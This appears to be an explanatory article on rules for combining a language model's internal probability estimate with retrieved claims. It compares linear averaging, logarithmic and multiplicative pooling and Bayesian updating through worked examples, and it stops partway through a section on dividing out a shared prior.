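# How an AI assistant should combine its own estimate with retrieved claims

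## The problem and the quantities involved

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model outside text, such as web pages, database entries or calculator output, before it answers a question. Training has usually already inclined the model toward one answer. When the retrieved text supports a different answer, or supports the same answer more strongly, the assistant needs a rule for arriving at a single probability. Statisticians and philosophers studied this problem for human experts long before language models existed, and their solutions fall into three families. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, logarithmic and multiplicative pooling combine the odds, and supra-Bayesian updating treats each source's statement as evidence about the question. The three can give very different results for the same inputs.

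A model's *internal estimate*, or prior, is the probability it would assign to a possible answer to a user's question without any outside text. A search or tool call then adds text containing a *retrieved claim*, a statement that bears on the question, and the model assigns the answer a final probability in light of that text. Kawada and Kellis (2026) set the problem up this way in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* and illustrate it with the sum 4 × 28 + 15. The right answer is 127, but a faulty calculator returns 137. Checking the last digit does not expose the error, and if the model was already prone to make the same mistake, the calculator reinforces it. In ordinary use, the question and the retrieved text reach the model together, so nobody sees the internal estimate. Obtaining it requires asking the question again without the retrieved text.

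### What an internal estimate is in a language model

There are three common ways to estimate a model's confidence in a claim. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate them with the question of whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. The simplest is stated confidence, which means asking the model how sure it is and using its reply, say 75%, as the estimate. Repeated sampling means asking the model 100 times who directed the film and counting the answers. If 95 name Fincher, the estimate is about 95%; if 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is about 40%. The third method uses the probability a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A researcher can ask the model whether the statement about Fincher is true or false and read off the probability of the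 token "True".

Keeling and Street find problems with all three ways of measuring a model's confidence. A stated confidence is sampled text, so a second run may produce a different figure. Sampling frequencies depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. At a low enough temperature, a model that only slightly favors an answer will give it every time. Token probabilities apply to strings of text, and it is unclear how to convert them into a degree of confidence in a claim. Keeling and Street also think it an open question whether language models have degrees of belief. The combination rules work without an answer to that question, because they require only a number that behaves like a probability. The practical problem is that the three measures can differ widely.

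*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of five models, finds that stated confidence is on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probability on the same items. Sampling can also mislead. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, now an old model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, although it gave the 70/30 split correctly when asked for the whole distribution at once. The experiment did not measure confidence in a fact, since the prompt supplied the distribution, but it is still a good reason not to treat 200 identical answers as certainty.

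The token probability a model gives an answer can change with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before each answer. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The change also affected how the answers ranked by probability. On average, stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were right than token probability after the bare question, but a worse one than token probability after the original prompt. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) kept a statement fixed and swapped which of the letters A and B stood for "true". This moved the probability so much that the paper randomised the letters in all its experiments.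 Token probability and stated confidence can also refer to different answers. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), prompts for the two measures led models to the same option on only 73% of multiple-choice questions in African languages.

No method is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares all three on hard science questions and finds none reliable enough to decide alone when a model should abstain, though 50 questions are too few to rank them reliably. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) had more success combining two of the methods in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. In three open reasoning models, they averaged stated confidence with the agreement between just two samples. This average separated right answers from wrong ones better than either signal alone did with eight samples, apparently because each carries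 information the other lacks.

A model's decisions are also evidence of its estimate. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate context, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions contained information about the patient's true condition that the stated probabilities left out, although the gap was small for the strongest models. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) describes a similar mismatch, in a study of simulated demand, between the choice probabilities a model states and those its choices imply. An internal estimate of 0.30 therefore always depends on how it was measured, and any error in that measurement carries over into a finding that the model gives its own estimate too much or too little weight.

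### Probability, odds and evidence

The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to one. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of an agent that assigns 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative. If the agent buys bets at those prices, it pays 1.10 for a pair that returns 1 whichever outcome occurs. They test language models for such inconsistencies both within one chat and across separate chats, where a model has no access to its earlier answers.

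The *odds* of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.20 means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 0.50, negative below it and positive above it. They grow without limit as the probability approaches one. On this scale the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is as long as the step from 0.50 to 0.91, which fits the idea that near-certainty takes a lot of evidence.

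The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. (The probability of the evidence given the claim goes by the name "likelihood", a choice of word that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* describes as unfortunate but now unavoidable.) Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is then a single multiplication:

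odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so evidence adds on the log-odds scale. Alan Turing worked this way in 1940. According to a paper the NSA released in 2011, Turing called the likelihood ratio the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis and measured its logarithm in units called bans and decibans.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.20 probability that a shop is open, then sees a person walk out. The chance of seeing this in any given minute is 40% if the shop is open and 5% if it is closed, when the person might be a cleaner or the owner. The likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8, so the prior odds of 1 to 4 become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, a probability of about 0.67. In log-odds, −1.39 + 2.08 = 0.69. Seeing the person leave is strong evidence even though it was not very likely in either case, because the update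 depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

Now a second person comes out. If the two people are unconnected, the second sighting multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 16 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.94. But if they are a couple leaving together, the second sighting barely changes the odds. Two pieces of evidence are *conditionally independent* if, once you know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Under Bayes' rule, you can multiply their likelihood ratios only if this condition holds, and multiplying them when it doesn't is called *double counting*.

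The calculation also gives a benchmark for how much a prior should matter. With the likelihood ratio held fixed, raising the starting log-odds by one unit raises the final log-odds by one unit. Kawada and Kellis call the change in final log-odds per unit change in starting log-odds the *prior weight*, and it is exactly one for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. A prior weight below one means that the new information has displaced part of the prior instead of adding to it.

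*Calibration* is the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. In Keeling and Street's example, a model's estimates are calibrated if 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true.

### Four tasks that look alike

A great deal of confusion about combination rules comes from running different tasks together. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, distinguish four. ("Credence" is the philosophers' word for a degree of belief.)

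The oldest version of the problem is testimony. Witnesses flatly assert that something is true or false, and the listener has to decide how far to believe them. That depends on how reliable the witnesses are, but Easwaran and colleagues point out that "reliability" is ambiguous. It might mean how often the claim is true when the witness asserts it, or how often the witness asserts the claim when it is true. These can be very different. For example, a smoke alarm may go off in every fire even though most of its alarms are caused by burnt toast.

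In the problem of updating, the other party gives a probability. For example, someone who thinks a claim is 30% likely learns that someone else thinks it is 80% likely, and has to settle on a new probability. Easwaran and colleagues hold that Bayes' rule is the correct standard, which means treating the other person's number as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. But few people have a view on how likely a stranger would be to say exactly 80% if the claim were true, so simpler rules have attracted a good deal of interest.

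Forming a group opinion is a different task. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) imagine three climate experts who give probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to the same event and must present one figure to a government. The experts may all keep their own opinions afterwards. A committee might also give every member equal weight for the sake of fairness, even though some know more than others.

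The last task is handling disagreement between people who share all their evidence. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) discuss a well-known case from the philosopher David Christensen. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic look at the same restaurant bill, divide it in their heads, and get shares of $43 and $45. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers equal credence. Thomas Kelly argued in early work on the subject that a person who had responded correctly to the evidence could keep their original belief.

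An assistant with a search tool mostly faces the first two tasks. Most of what it retrieves is claims stated without a probability, such as the date of a treaty on a web page or a boiling point in a database. It retrieves probabilities less often, mainly in forecasting. ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, supplies a market price or a crowd forecast with some of its questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes this figure as the most powerful single input for those questions.

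Testimony is also weaker evidence than an established fact, and current models' estimates reflect this to some extent. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models the same sentence either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, the second wording moved the model's probability 2 to 9 percentage points less than the first. The experiment can't show whether that discount is the right size, because the data record only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability.

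The other two tasks are sometimes relevant to an assistant. A user who asks what economists think about a tariff wants a group opinion. When a retrieved page was already in the model's training data, the situation is somewhat like that of the two friends and their bill. But an assistant's job is usually to get the answer right, and it has no duty to be fair to a web page.

The distinction matters because a rule can suit one task and fail at another. Easwaran and colleagues discuss Christensen's example of a doctor who has worked out a drug dose and is 97% confident in it. A colleague, working independently, arrives at the same dose with 96% confidence. The average, 96.5%, is a reasonable summary of what the two doctors think, but it would be a strange new opinion for the first doctor, who would become less confident in the dose after an independent check supported it. A rule that adds up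 the evidence behind the two opinions avoids this problem, but it goes wrong when the opinions rest on the same evidence, where averaging does well. If two people each think rain is 80% likely because they read the same forecast, neither should become more confident on hearing from the other. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single pooling strategy works for every occasion.

### The running example

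One pair of numbers is enough to compare the rules. A user asks whether a new tram line will open before the end of the year. Without any retrieved text, the model's probability for this is 0.30. The assistant then finds a page on which a forecaster puts the probability at 0.80.

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal estimate | 0.30 | 3 to 7 | −0.85 |
| Retrieved report | 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |

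The 0.80 is a *report*, meaning a probability that a source gives for the question itself, not a measure of how often the forecaster is right. The assistant's conclusion should depend on how often the forecaster's 80% predictions come true and how often events the model puts at 30% happen, as well as on the two numbers. It should also depend on whether the forecaster had information about the tram line that the model lacked, or had only read the same press release.

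## Linear pooling: averaging the probabilities

The simplest way to combine two probabilities is to average them. A linear pool does this with a weight for each source. The weights are never negative and add up to one. For an assistant with one retrieved report, the formula is

combined probability = (1 − w) × internal estimate + w × report

where w is the weight on the report. In the tram example, equal weights give 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55. An assistant that trusts the forecaster three times as much as itself would set w to 0.75 and arrive at 0.675. Dietrich and List trace the rule to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, and possibly as far back as Laplace.

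Averaging with equal weights gives the internal estimate less influence than Bayes' rule does. When the internal estimate is 0.30 and the retrieved claim's probability is 0.80, a small change in the internal estimate's log-odds shifts the average's log-odds by only 0.42 times as much. Under Bayes' rule, the same change would shift the posterior log-odds by the full amount.

### The axioms behind the average

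The best-known argument for linear pooling starts from two requirements. *Eventwise independence* means that the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the sources give that event. *Unanimity preservation* means that if all the sources give the same probabilities, those are also the combined probabilities. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that with more than two possible worlds, linear pools are the only rules that meet both requirements. Dietrich and List state the theorem this way, but the original papers used a slightly different second requirement, that an event gets zero probability in the pool if every source gives it zero.

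An example with three possible worlds shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the tram line opens this year, next year, or later (if at all). The combined probability of "this year or next year" must equal the sum of the combined probabilities of "this year" and "next year". Eventwise independence requires the rule to calculate each of these three probabilities using only the sources' probabilities for that event. The probabilities add up correctly for every possible set of inputs only if the rule multiplies each source's probability by a fixed number and adds the results. Unanimity preservation then requires those fixed numbers to sum to one.

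With only two worlds, "opens this year" and "does not", the combined probabilities only have to add up to one, and many rules besides averaging meet that condition. The theorem therefore gives an assistant no reason to average when it has only a single yes/no question.

For the same reason, the weights can't vary by topic within one set of probabilities. Suppose the model gives the three dates 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, and the forecaster gives them 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. Equal weights produce 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25, which add up to one. Now suppose the assistant thinks the forecaster is poor at judging next year's openings and cuts the forecaster's weight to 0.2 for that date only. The middle figure becomes 0.26, and the total rises to 1.06.

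An assistant can still use different weights for claims about tram openings and claims about drug doses if it never needs the probability of a claim that combines the two. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* studies this kind of case, in which someone might want the probability of rain and the probability of an interest-rate rise, but not the probability of "rain or an interest-rate rise".

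Eventwise independence prevents anyone from influencing the answer by choosing which other questions to ask. For example, splitting "later" into five separate years, or adding a question about the weather, doesn't change the combined probability of an opening this year.

Eventwise independence also rules out some sensible reasoning. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. He asks two political science professors he doesn't know, and also asks them whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor gives that a positive probability, the man would ignore that professor's opinion about the residence. Eventwise independence doesn't allow this, because the answer about extraterrestrials must not affect the pooled probability of New Jersey. Similarly, an assistant couldn't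 discount a page's other claims because the page put the tram line in the wrong country.

### When averaging is exactly right

Averaging gives the correct probability when the two numbers describe alternative cases, only one of which holds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.30 if the user means the English city and 0.80 if the user means the American one, and the two readings are equally likely. Of 100 such users, 50 mean the English city, and the claim is true for 15 of them. The other 50 mean the American city, and the claim is true for 40 of them. The claim is true for 55 of the 100 users, so the correct probability is 0.55, the average of 0.30 and 0.80.

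The weights here are the probabilities of the two readings, not measures of expertise. If 90 out of 100 users mean the English city, the pooled probability is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.35, even if the source on Massachusetts is much better.

An assistant can face a similar choice between cases when it isn't sure what a page is about. Suppose it is 70% sure that the forecaster's page is about the user's tram line and not another one in the same city. It would adopt the forecaster's 0.80 if the page is about the right line and keep its own 0.30 otherwise, so its combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.65. Averaging over retrieved passages is justified in the same way only if each weight is the probability that the passage is the relevant one.

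This argument doesn't apply if the page is definitely about the right line. The forecaster may know that the track is finished, while the model's estimate may reflect that the operator usually misses its deadlines. Both are evidence about the same opening, so the assistant should use both.

### Staying between the inputs

An average is never higher than the highest input or lower than the lowest, which is why it worked poorly for the two doctors who calculated the dose independently. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, look at unrelated evidence and each arrive at 0.80. Each one's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, so together they justify odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The average is still 0.80, so the second forecaster's evidence adds nothing to the first's.

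*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves more generally that if forecasters use their information accurately, a rule that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts never makes full use of that information in practice. Changing the weights therefore can't solve the problem.

Averaging also fails when one source is rightly certain. If the forecaster has seen an official notice moving the opening to next year and correctly reports a probability of zero, an equal-weight average still gives the line a 15% chance of opening this year.

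Averaging also spoils calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated, unless one forecast has all the weight. The two forecasters above can illustrate this. Suppose that half of all claims are true and that each forecaster always reports either 0.80 or 0.20:

| Reports | Claims out of 100 | Average | Share that are true |
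|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.80 | 34 | 0.80 | 94% |
| One of each | 32 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Both 0.20 | 34 | 0.20 | 6% |

Each forecaster is calibrated, but their average is underconfident at both ends. Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average first and then adjust the result with a curve fitted to past outcomes. An assistant can do this only if it has a record of similar questions and their answers. (The Cambridge example is no exception to their theorem. Each of its two probabilities is calibrated only for the users who mean that city.)

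How much the error matters depends on the decision. Tammet and colleagues prove that the equal-weight average of two probabilities is above 0.5 exactly when their multiplicative pool is. An assistant that only has to judge whether something is more likely than not will therefore give the same answer under either rule. But an assistant that acts only when it is at least 90% sure would act on 0.94 and not on 0.80.

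### New evidence and the order of sources

A group that averages its members' opinions can be led into a guaranteed loss. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) imagine a company, Acme Corp, whose board is evenly split. One half gives a planned anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other half reverses these chances. Everyone agrees that the two factories' outcomes are independent.

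A stockbroker offers the board a bet. Acme pays $20,000 and gets back $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves of the board put the chance of this at 5/9, so the expected gain is about $560 and the board accepts.

A year later the anvil factory fails, so the first bet will now pay only if the balloon factory succeeds. The stockbroker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and returns $37,000 if the balloon factory fails. Half the board still gives the balloon factory a 2/3 chance of success, and the other half gives it 1/3. The average is 1/2, so the expected gain is $500 and the board accepts again. Acme has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whatever happens. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker could have offered the opposite second bet, with the same result.

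The loss arises because averaging does not *commute* with conditioning, which means the result depends on whether the group averages before or after it updates on new evidence. At the start, the board's averaged probabilities implied that balloons would have a 5/9 chance if anvils failed. When anvils did fail, the members' updated probabilities for balloons averaged 1/2.

The difference comes from the weights. The half of the board that favored balloons had considered an anvil failure twice as likely as the other half had. Conditioning the averaged probabilities on the failure therefore raises that half's weight from 1/2 to 2/3, but the board kept the two weights equal. Russell and colleagues show that a weighted average with fixed weights avoids this problem only if one member has all the weight.

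The same thing can happen to an assistant. Suppose that after finding the forecaster's page, it learns that the tram line has just received its safety certificate. Neither estimate reflected this, and the likelihood ratio is 4 for both the model and the forecaster. If the assistant averages first and then updates, the average rises from 0.55 to 0.83. If it first updates both probabilities, to 0.63 and 0.94, their average is 0.79.

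Order also matters when an assistant averages in one source at a time. Suppose a second page gives the tram line a probability of 0.40. If the assistant averages its 0.30 with the first page's 0.80, then averages the result with 0.40, using equal weights each time, it gets 0.55 and then 0.475. In the opposite order it gets 0.35 and then 0.575, because the last page always has half of the total weight.

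For a single question, this is easy to fix by giving the first report a weight of 1/2 and the second a weight of 1/3. The result is then 0.50 in either order. *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (Romeijn, 2020) gives the general formula for splitting a pool into steps like this.

The repair is not enough if the answer to one question affects others. An assistant that becomes more confident about the tram line may also become more confident that a café planned for one of its stops will open, and the next source might be about the café. The usual way to update the café's probability is Jeffrey conditionalization. It keeps the probability that the café opens given that the line opens, and the probability that it opens given that the line doesn't, and changes only the weights of those two possibilities. Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Jeffrey Pooling* that, for someone who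 updates this way, multiplicative pooling is the only standard rule under which the order of the sources never matters.

### The dispute over Bayes' rule

*Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) examines whether someone who follows Bayes' rule could ever have a reason to average experts' probabilities. It considers experts who started with the same opinions as the listener and have since learned more. A listener who hears from one such expert should adopt that expert's probability. The problem is harder when two experts have learned different things.

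The listener can't then take a weighted average of the two reports and the shared prior with all three weights positive. Suppose the prior is 0.50 and each weight is 1/3. If the first expert reports 0.60, the listener moves to 0.60 and should expect their estimate after hearing the second expert to average 0.60 too. For the formula to give that result, the second expert's reports would have to average 0.70. By the same argument, if the second expert reports 0.70, the first expert's reports would have to average 0.90. Each expert would have to be further from the prior than the other, on average, which is impossible. Averaging only the two reports, without the prior, is coherent only if the two experts always agree, or if one of them has all the weight because the other adds no information.

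Some linear formulas work, but one of their weights is negative. The simplest adds the two reports and subtracts the prior, because both reports include the shared prior and adding them counts it twice. This formula can be right when hearing one expert's report doesn't change what the listener expects, on average, from the other's.

The weights are different in another case from the paper. Suppose two experts are estimating the probability that the next tram line will open on time, and both start out considering every long-run rate of on-time openings equally likely. Each looks at eight past lines, with no overlap between the two sets, and finds that seven opened on time. Under the standard formula for this problem, each reports (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.80. Someone who had seen all 16 lines would report (14 + 1)/(16 + 2) = 0.83, which is higher than either expert's estimate. A linear pool produces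 0.83 if each expert's report has a weight of 10/18 and the prior of 0.50 has a weight of −2/18.

An assistant that knows something the forecaster doesn't counts as one of the two experts, and its 0.30 is one of the reports. The prior is the probability both would have given before either learned anything specific to this line. Suppose that 20% of lines like this one open on schedule. The sum minus the prior is 0.30 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.90, because the evidence from both sides favors an opening. If half of such lines open on schedule, the result is 0.60, because the assistant's evidence now counts against an opening. The equal-weight average is 0.55 in both cases because it doesn't use the base rate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the name "generalized linear pool" for formulas of this kind, which are stated relative to a prior and have weights that need not add up to one.

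Philosophers have argued about how much of this counts against averaging. In 2007 Richard Bradley objected that averaging conflicts with Bayes' rule. In *Testimony as Evidence*, Steele (2012) first defends averaging against that objection and the problems with multiple sources, but finds that the defense requires a very delicate interpretation of the weights. Steele then proposes a minimal role that weights should play in any shortcut for Bayes' rule, and concludes that standard linear averaging doesn't give them that role.

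Bradley argued in 2018 that a listener who shares a prior with several experts, and defers to each of them, can average their opinions only if the experts always agree. Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, found a mathematical error in Bradley's paper that invalidates its main result.

The correction does little to help ordinary averaging, because the 1995 argument doesn't depend on Bradley's proof and already rules out positive weights on experts who sometimes disagree. A better defense is to question the assumptions of a shared prior and complete deference, which Romeijn points out may be too strict or even unrealistic. These are certainly strong assumptions to make about a web page.

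### Updating on the difference from an expected report

Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, showed how averaging can follow from Bayes' rule without those assumptions. The listener doesn't need a full account of how likely the source is to give each possible report. It is enough to specify the average report the listener expects and to require a certain kind of consistency from the updating formula. The formula for one source is then

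new probability = prior + w × (report − expected report)

The expected report has to be there because, in Bayesian updating, a person's expected new probability before hearing the evidence must equal their current one. So if the new probability is a straight-line function of the report, a report equal to the expected one must leave the prior unchanged.

The formula becomes an ordinary linear pool when the expected report equals the prior. In the tram example, if the assistant expected forecasters to say 0.30 on average and w is 0.5, its estimate moves to 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.55.

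But suppose the page belongs to the tram's promoters, and the assistant expected them to say about 0.60. Then 0.80 is only a little more optimistic than expected, and the new probability is 0.40. A report of 0.50 would lower the assistant's probability to 0.25, which no ordinary average could do, since 0.50 is higher than the assistant's own estimate. The probability falls because it is a bad sign when promoters are less optimistic than expected.

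Romeijn shows that, under certain modeling assumptions, the source's weight, w, equals the probability that the source would endorse the claim if it were true, minus the probability that it would do so if the claim were false. A source that endorses 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones would get a weight of 0.5. A source that endorses true and false claims equally often would get a weight of zero, however confident it sounded.

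The defense covers only one source and one question with a given prior, so it doesn't justify using the same weight everywhere. It also commits the assistant to a particular view of how strong the evidence is. With a prior of 0.30, an expected report of 0.30 and a w of 0.5, pooling the report of 0.80 amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. Even a report of complete certainty moves the assistant only to 0.65, a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. That might suit a report from an overconfident blogger, but it is far too low for the transport authority's announcement that the line opened this morning.

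With several sources, the formula has a separate term for each report's difference from its expected value, and the user has to choose weights that account for how the sources are related. When the sources are conditionally independent, Genest and Schervish derive a different formula, which multiplies terms instead of adding them.

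## Logarithmic and multiplicative pooling: combining the odds

Instead of averaging probabilities, an assistant can combine log-odds, the scale on which independent evidence adds. For a yes/no question and one retrieved report, the formula is

pooled log-odds = w1 × internal log-odds + w2 × reported log-odds

If the two weights add to one, the result is a *logarithmic pool*, which philosophers often call a geometric pool. If both weights are one, it is a *multiplicative pool*. In the tram example, the internal log-odds are −0.85 and the reported log-odds are 1.39. Weights of one half give pooled log-odds of 0.27, a probability of 0.57. Weights of one give 0.54, a probability of 0.63. The multiplicative pool's odds are the product of 3/7 and 4, and the equal-weight logarithmic pool's odds are the square root of that product.

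The weight on the prior, w1, is 1 in the multiplicative pool, as in Bayes' rule, and 1/2 in the equal-weight logarithmic pool.

When there are more than two possible answers, the assistant raises each source's probability for an answer to the power of that source's weight, multiplies the results for each answer, and rescales the products to add up to one. Some methods for generating text apply the same formula to next-token probabilities.

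### The veto

If either source gives an answer zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero, however confident the other source is. This helps when the zero is justified. For example, if the forecaster has seen an official notice of a delay, both pools correctly give zero, unlike the average.

But a zero can also be a mistake, or 0.4% rounded down, and then no amount of contrary evidence can overcome it. If one source gives a probability of zero and another gives one, the formula is undefined. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by applying these pools only to sources that give every possibility a probability above zero. Easwaran and colleagues start with almost certain sources and let them approach certainty together. Opposite certainties then cancel in pairs, so six sources certain of "yes" and five certain of "no" amount to one source certain of "yes".

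An assistant could also cap extreme reports, but the result depends on the cap chosen. With an internal estimate of 30%, treating a report of zero as 1% gives a logarithmic pool of 6%, while treating it as 0.1% gives 2%.

### Updating before or after pooling

Averaging gave different results depending on whether the assistant learned of the tram line's safety certificate before or after it pooled. A short calculation shows when combining log-odds avoids this. Suppose both sources learn the same new evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio. Call the logarithm of that ratio e, and the two sources' log-odds l1 and l2. The evidence adds e to each source's log-odds, so the two orders give:

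- Update, then pool: w1(l1 + e) + w2(l2 + e) = w1·l1 + w2·l2 + (w1 + w2)e
- Pool, then update: w1·l1 + w2·l2 + e

Updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after pooling, for all evidence, exactly when the weights add up to one. A rule with this property is *externally Bayesian*, a requirement Madansky proposed in 1964. The certificate has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the equal-weight logarithmic pool from 0.57 to 0.84 in either order.

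The same property would have saved Acme Corp's board from its guaranteed loss. A logarithmic pool of the two halves' opinions gives each of the four possible outcomes for the two factories a probability of 1/4. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds is then 1/2 instead of 5/9, so the board turns down the first bet.

The multiplicative pool isn't externally Bayesian. If the assistant pools first and then learns of the certificate, it gets 0.87. If both estimates already include the certificate, it gets 0.96, because it has counted the certificate twice.

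Suppose only the forecaster knows about the certificate, and reports 0.94 instead of 0.80. The multiplicative pool of 0.30 and 0.94 is 0.87, the same result the assistant would get by pooling first and then reading about the certificate itself. Dietrich and List call this property *individualwise Bayesianity*. It means that it makes no difference whether one source learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. In the formula, the forecaster's evidence contributes w2 × e, so the property requires w2 to be one. The logarithmic pool halves the effect of the certificate and gives 0.72, instead of the 0.84 it would give if the assistant read about the certificate after pooling.

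Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative pools are the only individualwise Bayesian rules, if the definition allows for a fixed correction term like the one for a shared prior described below. Their case for the logarithmic pool is weaker because some rules whose weights change with the opinions are also externally Bayesian and preserve unanimity. The further axioms that rule these out are technical and not especially compelling.

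### Same information or separate information

Dietrich and List choose between the pools according to whether the sources have the same information. If the sources have exactly the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, new information reaches all of them at once, so external Bayesianity is the sensible requirement. If each source has private information, the sensible requirement is individualwise Bayesianity.

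The two pools also give different results when sources agree. If two climate experts both put the probability of an event at 0.9, the logarithmic pool stays at 0.9, which is right if they read the same data in the same way. The multiplicative pool rises to about 0.99, because multiplying the odds counts their data as separate evidence.

Therefore, if the assistant and the forecaster have both read only the same press release, there is a case for 0.57. If they learned about the tram line from unconnected sources, there is a case for multiplying their odds instead. In most real cases the evidence is partly shared, and neither pool is exactly right.

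Two estimates based on the same information can still support each other if their errors are independent. In Easwaran and colleagues' restaurant bill example, the two friends share all their evidence, but one friend's arithmetic mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. If both get $43, each should become more confident, just as if they had separate evidence. An assistant that does a sum itself and then calls a calculator is in a similar position, unless the two are prone to the same error.

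In the bill example, the evidence settles the answer. Easwaran and colleagues use a weather forecast to show what changes when it doesn't. Two meteorologists study the same data, which supports a probability of rain of either 0.6 or 0.4, depending on how one reads it. Each is 75% confident that 0.6 is the right reading, so each gives rain a probability of 0.55. Their agreement is evidence about the reading, and multiplying their odds of 3 to 1 gives 9 to 1, or 90% confidence in 0.6. The probability of rain is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. A logarithmic pool of the two forecasts would have stayed at 0.55. Multiplying the odds of rain directly would have given 0.60, which is the right probability only for someone certain of the 0.6 reading.

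### Synergy

When two forecasters with unrelated evidence both report 0.80, the multiplicative pool is 0.94, higher than either report. Easwaran and colleagues call this *synergy*. They named the rule *upco*, for "updating on the credences of others", though the formula goes back at least to an 1857 article by George Boole on testimony.

Easwaran and colleagues argue that synergy is a merit, even though nobody in the group was 94% confident, and that rules without it are defective. In one of their examples, two people watch a horse race and each is 80% confident that horse A won. Suppose you are one of them, and you think the other person is more likely to say "80%" if A won than if A lost. Their report is then evidence that A won, so it should raise your confidence, whatever your confidence was before. A rule that leaves you at 80% ignores this evidence.

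The logarithmic pool has no synergy on yes/no questions, because its result always lies between the two inputs. In the example of the two doctors and the drug dose, it is therefore wrong in the same way as averaging, while the multiplicative pool gives more than 99.8%.

Synergy also means that when sources are independent and equally reliable, only the margin between the two sides matters. If ten independent jurors, each right 80% of the time, all vote the same way, the evidence is exactly as strong as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000 among such jurors, because each pair of opposing votes cancels. Many people would find the unanimous vote more convincing, perhaps because such a close split makes them doubt that the jurors are 80% reliable.

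The size of the effect depends on taking each report at face value. The multiplicative pool matches Bayes' rule if a source is four times as likely to report 0.80 when the claim is true as when it is false, nine times as likely to report 0.90, and so on. A report of 0.50 is equally likely in either case, so it changes nothing.

### Dividing out a shared prior

A common objection to multiplicative pooling uses a fair die. Two people each say that the probability of rolling a six is 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. Multiplying the odds gives 1 to 25, a probability of 1/26, even though neither person has any evidence against a six.

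The error comes from counting their shared starting point twice. Suppose two sources begin with the same prior log-odds, l0, and then learn separate pieces of evidence that add e1 and e2. Their log-odds become l0 + e1 and l0 + e2, and the sum of these contains l0 twice. Someone with all the evidence would have l0 + e1 + e2, so the correct formula is

pooled log-odds = internal log-odds + reported log-odds − shared prior log-odds

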